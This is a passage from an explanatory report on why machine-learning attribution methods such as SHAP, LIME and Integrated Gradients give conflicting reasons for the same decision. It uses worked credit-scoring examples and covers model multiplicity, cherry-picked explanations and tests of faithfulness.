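| Remove the feature from this applicant | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |

The missed payment is the main reason in the first two rows and the least important one in the third. Only the Shapley values add up to exactly the 16 points, but that doesn't make the other rows false. The 10 in the last row is the number of points the applicant would lose if her debts were no longer high and nothing else changed, which may be what she most wants to know.

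The scores also depend on the reference input. If the lender compared her with someone who also had high debts but neither of the other problems, her short time in the job would get all 10 points and her debts would get none. Sarpong and Commey use a model of this kind, *f* = *x*₁*x*₂, to show that two methods can disagree when neither contains an error.

Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues (2026), in *GRANITE*, trace disagreement to differences in how methods treat interactions and how they treat features that depend on each other. They propose dividing the data into regions where both effects are small, so that the methods agree. They illustrate this with the model 3*X*₁*X*₂ + *X*₃ + 2*X*₄, where *X*₂ is either −1 or 1, each half of the time. For a case with *X*₁ = *X*₂ = 1, a method that adds *X*₁ alone gives it a contribution of 0, because the positive and negative values of *X*₂ cancel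 out, while a method that removes *X*₁ from the full set of features gives it 3. In the region where *X*₂ = 1, the first term is 3*X*₁, and both methods give 3.

*X*₄ shows the effect of dependence. In this example, *X*₃ and *X*₄ tend to rise together, so when *X*₄ is 1, the expected value of *X*₃ is about 0.76. The conditional version adds this to the 2 points that *X*₄ contributes directly and gives about 2.76, while the marginal version gives 2. Herbinger and colleagues remove this difference by splitting the cases by the value of *X*₃.

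They then tested the idea on a model that predicts hourly bicycle rentals from ten features, such as the time, the weather and whether it is a working day. The program split the data mainly into working days and other days, because people rent bicycles at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days. Across three types of model, one split left 26% to 30% of the original disagreement about interactions, and three levels of splits, which create at most eight regions, left 3% or 4%. For disagreement between marginal and conditional effects of single features, three levels left 11% to 16%. The team learned the regions on training data and measured disagreement on separate test data, so the improvement isn't simply a result of fitting the regions to the cases used to measure it.

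Regions work best when effects change abruptly, as they do between working days and weekends. Herbinger and colleagues acknowledge that smooth changes may require many regions, which would be hard to understand. Their definition of disagreement leaves out differences caused by random sampling or by measuring a slope instead of a contribution.

Restricting the comparison to a region where the methods agree also changes whom the applicant is compared with. If a lender compares her only with other people who have high debts, the methods may agree that her short time in the job added 10 points to her score. They would attribute none of the score to her debts, because everyone in that region has high debts. A reader who doesn't know how the lender defined the region would miss that her debts and her short time in the job raised her score in combination.

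### The size of the neighbourhood

Some methods use the model's behavior on inputs very close to the applicant's, and others use inputs much further away. Sarpong and Commey illustrate this with *f* = 1 − *e*^(−5*x*), a curve that rises steeply and then levels off. At *x* = 1 the output is 0.993, all of it due to *x*, the only feature, but the gradient is just 0.034 because the curve is almost flat there. If *x* were an applicant's debts, and they were already so large that a little more made almost no difference, the gradient would make them look nearly irrelevant. Integrated Gradients, starting from zero, attributes the full 0.993 to them.

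LIME has an adjustable neighbourhood, since users can decide how quickly the weight of a copy falls as it becomes less like the original. Return to the 10 points for high debts combined with a short time in the job, and leave out the missed payment. There are four possible copies: one keeps both problems, two keep one each, and one keeps neither. The model gives 10 points to the first copy and 0 to the others. Fitting a straight-line formula with no penalty for complexity produces these results:

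| Weight of copy with both problems | Weight of each copy with one | Weight of copy with neither | LIME's number for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 8 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 10 |

The number doubles as the neighbourhood shrinks, even though the model and the applicant are the same in every row. KernelSHAP fits the same sort of formula, with weights that guarantee the result equals the Shapley value if the program uses every possible copy. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee this.

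In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) proved that eight common methods each find the linear formula that best imitates the model on some set of altered copies of the input. The methods disagree because they use different copies and because some require the formula to match the model's outputs, while others require it to match the model's slopes.

| Method | Altered copies | What the formula has to match |
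|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Vanishingly small random changes | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random changes of a chosen size | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random changes of a chosen size | Outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | All features shrunk together, by any amount down to zero | Slopes |
| Gradient times Input | All features shrunk together, by almost nothing | Slopes |
| LIME | Some features set to zero, with more weight on copies close to the original | Outputs |
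| KernelSHAP | Some features set to zero, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | One feature singled out at a time | Outputs |

Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and Gradient times Input with Integrated Gradients. The methods in each pair agree because one turns into the other as its neighbourhood shrinks.

Han and colleagues also proved that no explanation can be best everywhere. If a linear formula imitates the model well in one neighbourhood, there is always another neighbourhood where its largest error is at least as big as the best linear formula's largest error over all inputs. The more the model curves, the larger this minimum error. For a linear model the minimum is zero, so the theorem doesn't explain the conflict over 2*a* + 3*b*. It also shows only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood could consist of inputs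 no applicant would ever have.

Their experiments suggest that the theorem matters in practice. They used data on life expectancy from the World Health Organization and on home-equity loans, and explained predictions for 100 test cases from each. They then altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the prediction changed, since a good method should rank features low only if changing them has little effect. When they set the features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input did best. When they added small random changes instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best. A vendor could therefore make either group of methods look better by choosing the test that favors it.

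Han and colleagues argue for choosing a method that recovers a model's weights when the model is itself linear. For continuous features like income, this standard favours methods such as the gradient and SmoothGrad, which return the weights 2 and 3 in the example, while the others return 8 and 3. But the standard is only appropriate if the user wants to know the model's formula. An applicant who asks what made her score 11 is better served by 8 and 3, which add up to it. Han and colleagues also show that Integrated Gradients would recover the weights with one small change, leaving out the multiplication by the input. So the two groups of methods report different things here, and failing to recover the weights doesn't mean that a method has described the model incorrectly.

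### Sampling error

Sampling error is another cause of disagreement, and the only one so far that more computing can reduce. An exact Shapley calculation needs the value function for every possible set of features. With 20 features, that means 2²⁰ sets, about a million, and each one may require many runs of the model. Most programs therefore use a random sample.

In the 10-point interaction, whichever of the two problems is added second gets all 10 points, and the Shapley value is 5 for each because both orders are equally likely. If a program samples only 10 random orders, the split will be 7 to 3 or more uneven about a third of the time. An applicant could then be told that her debts mattered more than twice as much as her time in the job when the two mattered equally. The typical error is about 1.6 points with 10 orders and 0.16 with 1,000. Halving the error requires four times as many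 orders.

In simulations with a three-feature linear model, Chen and colleagues found that estimates of conditional values settled more slowly as the correlation between features increased. LIME's fitted formula may also reflect the peculiarities of a small sample. Han and colleagues note that, as far as they know, LIME programs skip the standard machine-learning practice of checking the formula on copies held back from the fitting. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable but no more accurate.

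### A diagnosis in four steps

Someone with two conflicting attributions can work through these causes in order. Sarpong and Commey propose a short procedure:

1. Check that both methods use the same output and the same features. One may explain the probability of default while the other explains its log odds, or one may treat "debts" as a single feature while the other has separate figures for cards and loans.
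2. Compare the value functions and the reference inputs.
3. Measure each method's sampling error by comparing its result with one from a much larger sample.
4. Report a real disagreement only if the conflict remains once the first three steps match.

For the applicant who owes €4,000, Gradient times Input assigned 8 to debts and Integrated Gradients assigned −2. Both explain the same score using the same two features, so they pass the first step, but they fail the second because Gradient times Input implicitly measures from zero while Integrated Gradients started from (5, 0). The disagreement disappears when both use (0, 0) as the reference input.

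Even a real disagreement found by this procedure may not reveal an error. For *f* = *a*²*b* at (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives *a* two thirds of the credit and *b* one third, while the Shapley value gives each half. Both methods explain the same output from the same reference input, and neither calculation uses sampling, so this is a real disagreement by the fourth step. The results differ because Integrated Gradients increases both features together, which gives *a* more credit because it is squared. The Shapley value switches each feature fully on or off, and since the output is nonzero only when both are on, they get equal credit.

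To catch such cases, the second of the four steps should also include a check that both methods follow the same path between the two inputs and alter features in the same way. For many pairs of methods, no setting will satisfy all of these conditions, because the path or the alterations define the method.

### Whether this kind of disagreement does harm

Conflicting attributions may not be a problem if the methods measure different things. Sarpong and Commey come close to this view when they write that it would be strange if methods that compute different quantities agreed. Han and colleagues say that two such explanations can each be accurate in their own domain. An engineer who chose both methods and knows their settings can learn something from the conflict. For example, if the gradient for debts is near zero but Integrated Gradients gives debts most of the attribution, the model's response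 to debts has probably levelled off.

Sarpong and Commey acknowledge, however, that users rarely see such settings, and they treat dependence on the reference input as a failure when a researcher doesn't state it. Even users who know the method's name may not know which calculation it used, because TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP for models built from decision trees, can use either of two value functions, which give different results when features are correlated. Vendors often justify Shapley values by citing a theorem that no other attributions have a certain set of desirable properties. Sundararajan and Najmi object that this uniqueness means little, because it applies only after someone has chosen a value function, and different choices give very different numbers.

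*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) goes further and argues that a single explanation reveals nothing tangible about a complex model unless the model's developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is stable for similar inputs. The lender's formula illustrates the reasoning. Suppose the applicant learns that her debts contributed −2 and her missed payment 3. If she also knows that the model is linear and that the reference input was (5, 0), she can find each weight by dividing the contribution by her difference from the reference. This gives −2 / −1 = 2 for debts and 3 / 1 = 3 for missed payments. She could then calculate anyone's score, apart from any fixed amount that the model adds for everyone. Without those two facts, she can't tell what would happen if she paid off €1,000, because countless models fit the same numbers.

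She also asked only why the lender refused her. The lender chooses which more precise question to answer, and it may have an interest in the result. For instance, with (4, 0) as the reference input, Integrated Gradients gives 0 for debts and 3 for the missed payment. These values are correct, because they compare her with someone who owes exactly as much as she does. If the lender doesn't tell her that, she will reasonably conclude that her debts played no part, although they supplied 8 of her 11 points.

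## Why different models give different reasons for the same decision

A lender that fixes every setting of its attribution method can still get different reasons for the same refusal if it replaces its model with another that predicts about as well. This can happen because many models have nearly equal accuracy but work differently inside, which is called model multiplicity. The statistician Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, named it the Rashomon Effect, after a Japanese film in which four witnesses report the same facts about a death but tell very different stories.

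Breiman's simplest example is a linear formula that predicts an outcome from five variables out of 30. There are about 140,000 ways to choose the five, and usually many of the resulting formulas have an error within 1% of the lowest. In his illustration, one such formula uses variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27, another uses 5, 6, 15, 21 and 22, and a third uses 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28. Only variable 8 appears more than once, so each formula would give a researcher a different idea of which variables matter.

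The effect also occurs in more complex models. When Breiman removed a random 2% or 3% of the training data, he could get a quite different decision tree with almost the same error. He also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple data, changing only the random starting weights. The runs produced 32 distinct solutions with about equal error, and each gave a different picture of the data.

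### Two lenders and one applicant

Suppose two lenders train models on the same past loans. In these records, a borrower's credit card limit is usually about a tenth of her annual income, because banks give higher limits to people who earn more. Lender A's model uses only income, and its score is income in thousands of euros. Lender B's model uses only the card limit, and its score is 10 times the limit in thousands of euros. Both lenders approve scores of 35 or more.

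An applicant earns €31,000 and has a card limit of €3,000. She scores 31 with A and 30 with B, so both refuse her. An average applicant, with €40,000 and a limit of €4,000, scores 40 with both. Compared with that average, her attributions are:

| | Income | Card limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lender A | −9 | 0 |
| Lender B | 0 | −10 |

Each attribution is faithful to its own model. If a tester raises only the applicant's income, to €40,000, A approves her and B's score stays at 30. If the tester raises only the card limit, to €4,000, B approves her and A's score stays at 31. A conditional value function would hide this difference by giving each feature about half the credit in both models.

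The difference matters if she acts on what she learns. A pay rise to €36,000 would get her a loan from A, but not from B unless her bank also raised her card limit. The past loans can't show which lender has found the real cause of default, because borrowers with low incomes nearly always had low card limits too. The cause could also be something else linked to both, such as insecure work.

### Models that agree on the decision but not on the reasons

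In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) measured how often this happens with real data, using 24 public datasets from fields such as credit, medicine, criminal justice and physics. The datasets had between 4 and 856 features. Thackshanaramana trained five models on each dataset. Four were built from decision trees (XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a random forest), and the fifth was a logistic regression, which is linear. Average accuracy ranged from 79% for logistic regression to 83% for XGBoost.

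The study compared explanations only for test cases on which all five models made the same prediction, about 68% of cases on average. For each case, it ranked the features by SHAP value and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of models, giving 93,510 correlations in all. The correlation averaged 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and the logistic regression. Overall, 35.4% of the correlations were below 0.5.

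In 76.8% of comparisons, the two models' explanations differed on at least one of their top three features, although only 8.0% had none of the three in common. On census data about income, XGBoost's explanations consistently ranked marital status, relationship and occupation highest, while logistic regression's ranked education, sex and age highest. The "relationship" feature includes the values "husband" and "wife", so it can stand in for sex much as the card limit stands in for income. An auditor who saw only XGBoost's explanations might miss this and conclude that sex played no part.

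The models made the "same prediction" in that they gave the same yes-or-no answer, but one could have estimated an applicant's risk at 55% and another at 95%. SHAP explains the estimate behind the answer, so some of the disagreement between their explanations may come from different estimates.

Thackshanaramana concludes that the main cause of disagreement is the family a model belongs to, such as tree-based or linear. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value doesn't depend on the other features, but a tree model can make the effect of a person's debts depend on how long they have been in their job. When the real pattern contains this kind of dependence, the two families will represent it differently, and more data won't remove the difference.

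This is a plausible cause, but the study probably overstates its effect. It used TreeSHAP for the tree models and KernelSHAP for the logistic regression, and these can fill in missing features in different ways, so part of the gap may come from the explanation method. When the study applied LIME to both families on five datasets, the gap fell from 0.261 to 0.078. Thackshanaramana argues that the gap shrank because LIME uses a linear formula for every model, which could also be right.

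The study's main control is weak too. Two XGBoost models trained on the same data with different random seeds had a correlation of exactly 1.000, which the paper takes as proof that randomness in training explains none of the gap. However, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that XGBoost's boosted trees are deterministic unless the program samples rows and columns at random. The study used XGBoost's default settings, which include every row and column, so the two models were probably identical.

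A further comparison included neural networks:

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Correlations below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two linear models | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Two tree models | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Two neural networks | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Tree and neural network | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural network | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Two neural networks agreed on the reasons for the same decision only slightly more than a linear model and a tree model did. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that differences between model families don't explain why the two networks disagreed, and suspects that randomness in training does.

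### A score for agreement between models

Thackshanaramana also proposes an Explanation Reliability Score for a single decision. It requires *k* models that make the same prediction for an input *x*:

R(*x*) = [2 / (*k*(*k* − 1))] × Σ ρ(φ*ᵢ*(*x*), φ*ⱼ*(*x*))

Here φ*ᵢ*(*x*) is the list of SHAP values from model *i*, ρ is the rank correlation, and the sum covers every pair of models once. The *k* models form *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs, so R(*x*) is the average pairwise correlation. If three models have pairwise correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4, R(*x*) is 0.6.

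Thackshanaramana treats an explanation as stable if the score is above 0.7 and as tentative if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and advises against presenting any one model's explanation as definitive if it is below 0.5. To test these cutoffs, Thackshanaramana calculated the score from four models and checked whether the fifth agreed. It agreed in 89.2% of cases with scores above 0.7 and 34.1% of those with scores below 0.5. But the cutoffs came from the same datasets as the test, and Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic without statistical guarantees.

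The score also depends on which models someone includes. With the study's average correlations, the five models would score 0.57. Leaving out the logistic regression would raise that to 0.68, close to "stable", without any change to the lender's own model. The score doesn't measure faithfulness either. Lenders A and B rank their two features in opposite order, so their models would score −1, the lowest possible value, although both explanations are faithful.

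### Retraining with a new random seed

Other studies have tested the effect of randomness in training more directly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) trained 50 models on the same data with different seeds. The training program sampled 80% of the data at random, so the seeds could make a difference. The order of 102 pairs of features, 23% of all pairs, was unstable in the SHAP rankings. The least stable pair had a flip rate of 0.51, about as unpredictable as a coin toss. When the split between training and test data also varied, 162 pairs were unstable.

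The paper's central claim is that no ranking of correlated features can have all the properties people want from it, including faithfulness and stability. This is plausible because if the records barely distinguish income from card limit, for example, chance differences in sampling can determine which one a model uses. Averaging the attributions over many models would give a more stable ranking, but that ranking might not describe the model that refused the applicant.

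Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested three sources of randomness in neural networks separately. For each of five datasets, they trained groups of 100 networks. The networks in each group differed only in their starting weights, in the order of the training data, or in dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within a set margin of the best, and compared the attributions of two networks only where both gave the same answer. On the three tabular datasets, changing the starting weights generally produced the lowest overlap in top features. On the two image datasets, the overlap varied less between the sources of randomness.

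Explanations did not always disagree more when more networks performed nearly as well as the best one, so the number of such networks is a poor predictor of how unstable an explanation will be. Apicella and colleagues also warn that low overlap between two networks' explanations does not prove that the networks work by different mechanisms.

*Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) compares four versions of a network that plans vehicle routes, each trained from a different seed. Across the versions, the same location had the highest attribution score only about half the time. Many locations had nearly equal scores, so a tiny difference could change which came first, and this result alone doesn't show that the versions planned in very different ways. But such a difference could still affect the explanations given by a lender that reports only the main reason for a decision. The lender could refuse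 the same person before and after a routine retraining and give her a different reason each time.

### One model with many counterfactuals

Even a single model can give several reasons for the same decision. Researchers may find several circuits that each explain one behaviour, and for most refusals, many different changes to the input would have reversed the decision.

Suppose a lender uses the earlier formula, *f* = 2*a* + 3*b*, but a high score is now good and the pass mark is 14. Here *a* is income in tens of thousands of euros and *b* is years in the current job. An applicant with an income of €40,000 and one year in the job scores 8 + 3 = 11. Another €15,000 of income would give 11 + 3 = 14, and another year in the job would give 8 + 6 = 14, so the lender can truthfully say that either change would have been enough. Smaller increases in both would also work, such as €7,500 and six months.

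Programs often look for the smallest change, but which change is smallest depends on the units. Here the extra year is a change of 1, and the extra income, recorded in tens of thousands of euros, is a change of 1.5. If the lender recorded income in hundreds of thousands of euros, the same pay rise would be a change of only 0.15. Programs can put features on a common scale first, but someone has to choose that scale too.

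Brughmans, Melis and Martens (2024), in *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations*, generated more than 192,000 explanations by running ten counterfactual programs, SHAP and a method that produces if-then rules on 40 datasets and two types of model. They describe the disagreement among the explanations as alarmingly high and attribute it mainly to the data and the type of program. They also found that a provider with several counterfactuals to choose from could include or leave out a particular feature as it wished.

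Brughmans and colleagues note that a counterfactual can be correct without being useful. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, programs that search for counterfactuals gave very different results for the same Australian credit application. One program changed only the entry for a bank account, and another only the entry for other investments. A third changed all 14 features, including the applicant's sex, and a fourth found no counterfactual. A fifth changed four features and cut the applicant's time in the job from 7 to 1, which no adviser would recommend.

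Even a sensible suggestion can fail when someone follows it. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) warns of a disconnect between a model's features and people's real-world actions. For example, the applicant at (4, 1) might earn the extra €15,000 by changing employers, but her time in the job would then fall to zero and her score would stay at 2 × 5.5 + 0 = 11.

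However, *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals (changes that would have led to a different decision), suggests that several different counterfactuals may be more helpful than the closest one alone. For example, an applicant who can't act on an explanation that calls for a higher income may be able to act on one that calls for waiting a year.

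### Reasons in the model and reasons in the world

Lender B could retrain its model every month and always get the same explanation, because the model has only one feature to use. That stability would not show that low card limits cause people to default. Rudin (2025) makes the underlying point in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that when many models are equally good, a modeller can't determine which one generated the data. If every near-best model relied on missed payments, the records would probably contain no good substitute for them, but missed payments might still not cause default.

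*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* likewise argues that even a perfect explanation of a model would not be a perfect explanation of the world, though people may take it for one. Its example is a model that predicts how well immigrants will integrate. A campaigner who wanted stricter language requirements could cite the weight the model gave to language and leave out government support.

A refused applicant wants to know why this lender refused her, not why borrowers default in general, so the lender arguably owes her the reasons its own model used. The EU court's ruling on automated credit assessment supports this view, since it concerns the procedure the company actually applied. On this view, Lender B must tell her about the card limit, even if 99 equally accurate models would have used income.

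This reply means that the lender has to explain the model that made the decision. It is also a reason not to use the Explanation Reliability Score to decide whether applicants receive an explanation. Thackshanaramana suggests that a practitioner could send a case that scored 0.38 to human review instead of giving any model's explanation. Human review may be valuable, but the applicant should still get an accurate account of the model that refused her.

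A refused applicant may have a separate complaint about the lender's choice of model. In Thackshanaramana's study, the five models were not unanimous on about 32% of test cases. Some of those disagreements reflect differences in accuracy, but in such a case one good model could refuse an applicant whom another would approve, and she would not learn this from a faithful explanation of the refusal.

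### How a provider can choose the explanation that suits it

A provider that must explain the model it used can still choose among many true explanations of that model. Barocas and colleagues warned in 2019 that explanations which highlight a few features, including the "principal reasons" that US law requires, give decision makers unchecked power.

*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, by researchers at the University of Antwerp and the business school INSEAD, describes three ways a provider can change the explanation of a decision without changing the model or its data. The provider can switch to another explanation method, change the settings of the same method, or rerun a method that has a random element until it gives a convenient result. In each case, the explanation can still be technically correct.

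Providers could have several motives for choosing one explanation over another. A bank might hide discrimination by telling a rejected applicant that a higher income would have changed the decision, without mentioning that belonging to a different demographic group would have changed it too. A carmaker might blame an accident on outside conditions. A recruiter might tell candidates that they needed a programming skill and show them an advertisement for a course. A provider could also discriminate through the explanations alone, by giving one group easy steps towards approval and another nearly impossible ones.

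This freedom does little harm when both sides want the same thing, as when a company's own engineers debug a model. It is more dangerous when their interests conflict, as between a bank and an applicant who suspects discrimination.

Outsiders would find cherry-picking hard to detect. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, also from Antwerp and INSEAD, defines it as giving an explanation other than the one that ranks first under the provider's own criterion. An auditor can check this only if the provider reports its criterion honestly. A provider could look at the results before announcing a reasonable criterion that favours the explanation it prefers.

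In one test, a provider secretly avoided counterfactual explanations that changed sex, relationship or marital status. An auditor who had the full stated procedure would have found no sign of this in the first 10 cases, but would have found it in 8 of the first 100. Ordinary quality measures would not reliably have revealed it either. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the explanations that avoided sensitive features changed fewer features on average than unrestricted ones, so they could look better. Nearly all refused applicants have only the explanations, and the paper concludes that detection is infeasible for people in that position in almost all realistic settings.

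## How to test whether an attribution is faithful to the model

An auditor who can run a lender's model can check an attribution by changing the model or the application, running the calculation again and seeing whether the results fit the explanation. She needs to do this even when two attributions agree, because both could be wrong. Researchers have developed several tests of this kind, but each can pass a bad attribution or fail a good one.

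### Randomising the model's weights

If an attribution describes what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image-recognition networks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting from the output, and recalculated the saliency maps at each stage. In a second version, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

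Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it traces the gradient back through the network, failed the test, as did Guided GradCAM, which builds on it. Their maps didn't change no matter how much of the network was randomized, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without using any model. The plain gradient passed, as did GradCAM, which marks broad regions of the image using the network's last convolutional layer.

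Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input gave mixed results. In one photograph, the shape of a bird was still visible in their maps after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when the team ignored plus and minus signs, but when they kept the signs, it fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by the input, so the input can remain visible in the map whatever the gradients are. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2021) confirmed that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, and found that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

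In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) questioned whether the failures were the methods' fault. A photograph in a standard dataset often contains one centred object. Even a random network may respond to that object, so a correct map for the trained network could resemble the map for the random one. They therefore designed tasks in which only part of the image mattered. In one, the network saw two photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs for a random network but only the espresso for the trained one, so it passed. Their evidence is mainly example maps, but a few clear examples are enough to show that the method can respond to what a network has learned.

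Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found the opposite problem: a method that ignored the model and returned random noise would do very well on the 2018 test. The test often measured similarity with SSIM, a score that depends partly on how two images vary together from pixel to pixel. Two maps of unrelated noise don't vary together, so they get a very low similarity score, which counts as a good result.

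Binder and colleagues also showed that a faithful map should sometimes stay partly the same after someone randomises part of a network. If the lower layers don't respond to the plain surface of a lake, no set of weights in the upper layers can make the lake affect the output, so a faithful method should give it almost no credit before or after those upper layers are randomised. Some networks also have connections that skip over layers. When the team randomised a single layer of one such network, its output scores still correlated with the original ones.

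Researchers still use the randomisation test in 2026, and the result can depend on how they measure similarity. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a small image classifier that produces its own map of important patches. The maps before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, which looks like a clear failure. But the top 10% of patches in the two maps overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance, which looks like a pass. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that after the last three layers were randomised, attributions from the SplitLRP method had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals, but a structural similarity (SSIM) of only about 0.45 to 0.56.

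*GeoXplain* (2026) applied the randomization test to a weather-forecasting model. Every attribution method it tested passed, losing its original patterns once the whole network was randomized. The paper calls passing necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy attribution. "Necessary" is too strong for the usual version of the test, because a faithful method can fail when the task is easy or when randomization barely changes the network. A pass shows that the attribution depends on the weights in some way, but not that it identifies the right features.

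### Deleting and inserting features

In a deletion test, the tester leaves the model unchanged and resets the input features to reference values one at a time, starting with the one the attribution ranks highest, and records the model's output after each step. If the ranking is right, the output should fall quickly. An insertion test starts from the reference input and restores the features in the same order, so the output should rise quickly if the ranking is right.

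In an invented example of a deletion test, a lender's risk score is 2*a* + 3*b* + *c*, where *a* is the applicant's debts in thousands of euros, *b* is the number of missed payments and *c* is the number of loan applications this year. An applicant at (6, 2, 3) scores 12 + 6 + 3 = 21. Gradient times Input gives 12, 6 and 3, which ranks debts first, while the plain gradient gives 2, 3 and 1, which ranks missed payments first. The tester runs the test twice, first resetting features to zero and then to an average applicant's values, (5, 0, 2), which score 12.

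| Features reset | To zero, debts first | To zero, missed payments first | To average, debts first | To average, missed payments first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| One | 9 | 15 | 19 | 15 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 13 | 13 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Average height of the curve | 7.5 | 9.5 | 16.2 | 14.8 |

The average height, which papers call the area under the curve, is the sum of the two middle values, half the first and half the last, divided by the three steps. A lower figure is better. Gradient times Input scores better when the tester resets features to zero, and the gradient scores better when the tester resets them to the average, though the model and both attributions are the same in both tests. A random order would average 10.5 in the first test and 16.5 in the second, so Gradient times Input is barely better than chance in the second.

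Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025), in *Back to the Baseline*, found the same instability in real networks. They applied more than 15 attribution methods to over 2,000 photographs and repeated the deletion test with different replacements for the deleted pixels, such as black, blur or noise. The ranking of the methods changed considerably with the replacement, and they proved that it changes even for linear models. The best methods are Gradient times Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE (which hides random parts of an image) if the tester sets features to zero, but the gradient and SmoothGrad if the tester adds random noise. Han and colleagues had seen much the same split in experiments on life expectancy and home loans.

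The insertion test seemed more reliable, because its rankings changed much less across 11 replacements. However, Picard and colleagues found that about 80% of the insertion score came from images very unlike those the network had been trained on. The test starts with an image that contains only the replacement, and the best score goes to the attribution that gets the network back to familiar images soonest. The starting point isn't neutral either, because many networks confidently recognise objects in these empty images.

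Replacing deleted pixels with values that remove more information tends to produce stranger images, and the model's output may then fall because the image is strange, not because the deleted pixels mattered. Picard and colleagues propose generating a replacement separately for each network, designed to leave the network's last layer before the output inactive. They report that this balances removing information against keeping the image normal better than existing replacements do, but testers still have to decide whether to use it, and their choice of replacement still affects the result.

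Another solution is to train the model on inputs with missing parts. Madsen and colleagues trained their language model on text with some words masked, so deleting a word by masking it produces an input like those the model was trained on. This removes one cause of misleading results, but the lender would have to train its model this way from the start.

A good deletion score shows that replacing the top-ranked features in a particular way has a large effect on this model's output. To interpret the score, a reader needs to know what replaced the features and how well a random ranking scored.

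### Removing features and retraining

Hooker and colleagues (2018) proposed retraining the model after removing features, so that unfamiliar inputs don't distort the result. This test is known as ROAR (for "remove and retrain"). *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) describes the procedure for images. The tester removes the top-ranked share of pixels from every training image, trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this with larger shares. If the removed pixels were important, the new classifiers should be much less accurate. According to the same paper, many attribution methods failed this test or the randomisation test.

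The new classifier was trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy is more likely to reflect lost information. But the tester is measuring a different model from the one that made the decision. This matters most when features can replace each other. In Lender A's records, income and the card limit could do so, though the lender's model used only income. If a tester removes income and retrains, the new model can use the card limit and predict almost as well. Income would then appear unimportant under ROAR, and an attribution that gave it all the credit would fail the test, even though it described Lender A's model exactly.

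If an attribution method passes this retraining test, its top-ranked features carry information that the remaining features can't replace. This is a finding about the data as much as about the model, so it may help a scientist decide which measurements to collect, but it is weak evidence about why the model refused one applicant. The test also takes a lot of compute, because it requires new training runs for every method and every share of features removed.

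### Models with a planted rule

None of these tests compares an attribution with a known right answer. *XAI-Units* (2025), which presents a set of models with known attributions, notes that most measures therefore show only how a method compares with other methods. Researchers can supply the right answer by writing the rule that determines the outcomes in the data. They might generate loan applications in which default depends only on debts and missed payments, train a model on them, and check whether an attribution gives any credit to the other features.

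*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses artificial tables of this kind, each with 5,000 cases and 20 features. In one of them, five features determine the outcome and the other 15 are noise. The researchers trained a neural network on each table and scored attribution methods only on cases the network classified correctly, about 840 to 920 of each 1,000 test cases. This is sensible, because an attribution can't recover the rule from a network that hasn't learned it. But a network could still classify a case correctly by luck or by relying partly on noise, and a faithful attribution would then score lower for showing this.

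Even when the rule is known, the tester must also decide what counts as the right attribution. For its linear table, *AGOP-IxG* multiplies each feature's weight by the feature's distance from the average and converts the results into shares. For the earlier rule 2*a* + 3*b*, an applicant at (4, 1) and an average of (5, 0), the shares would be 40% for debts and 60% for missed payments. A method that gave 8 and 3 would get a poor score, even though those values are correct when measured from zero. The paper's right answers for its other tables also multiply an input by a gradient, which could favour methods that do the same.

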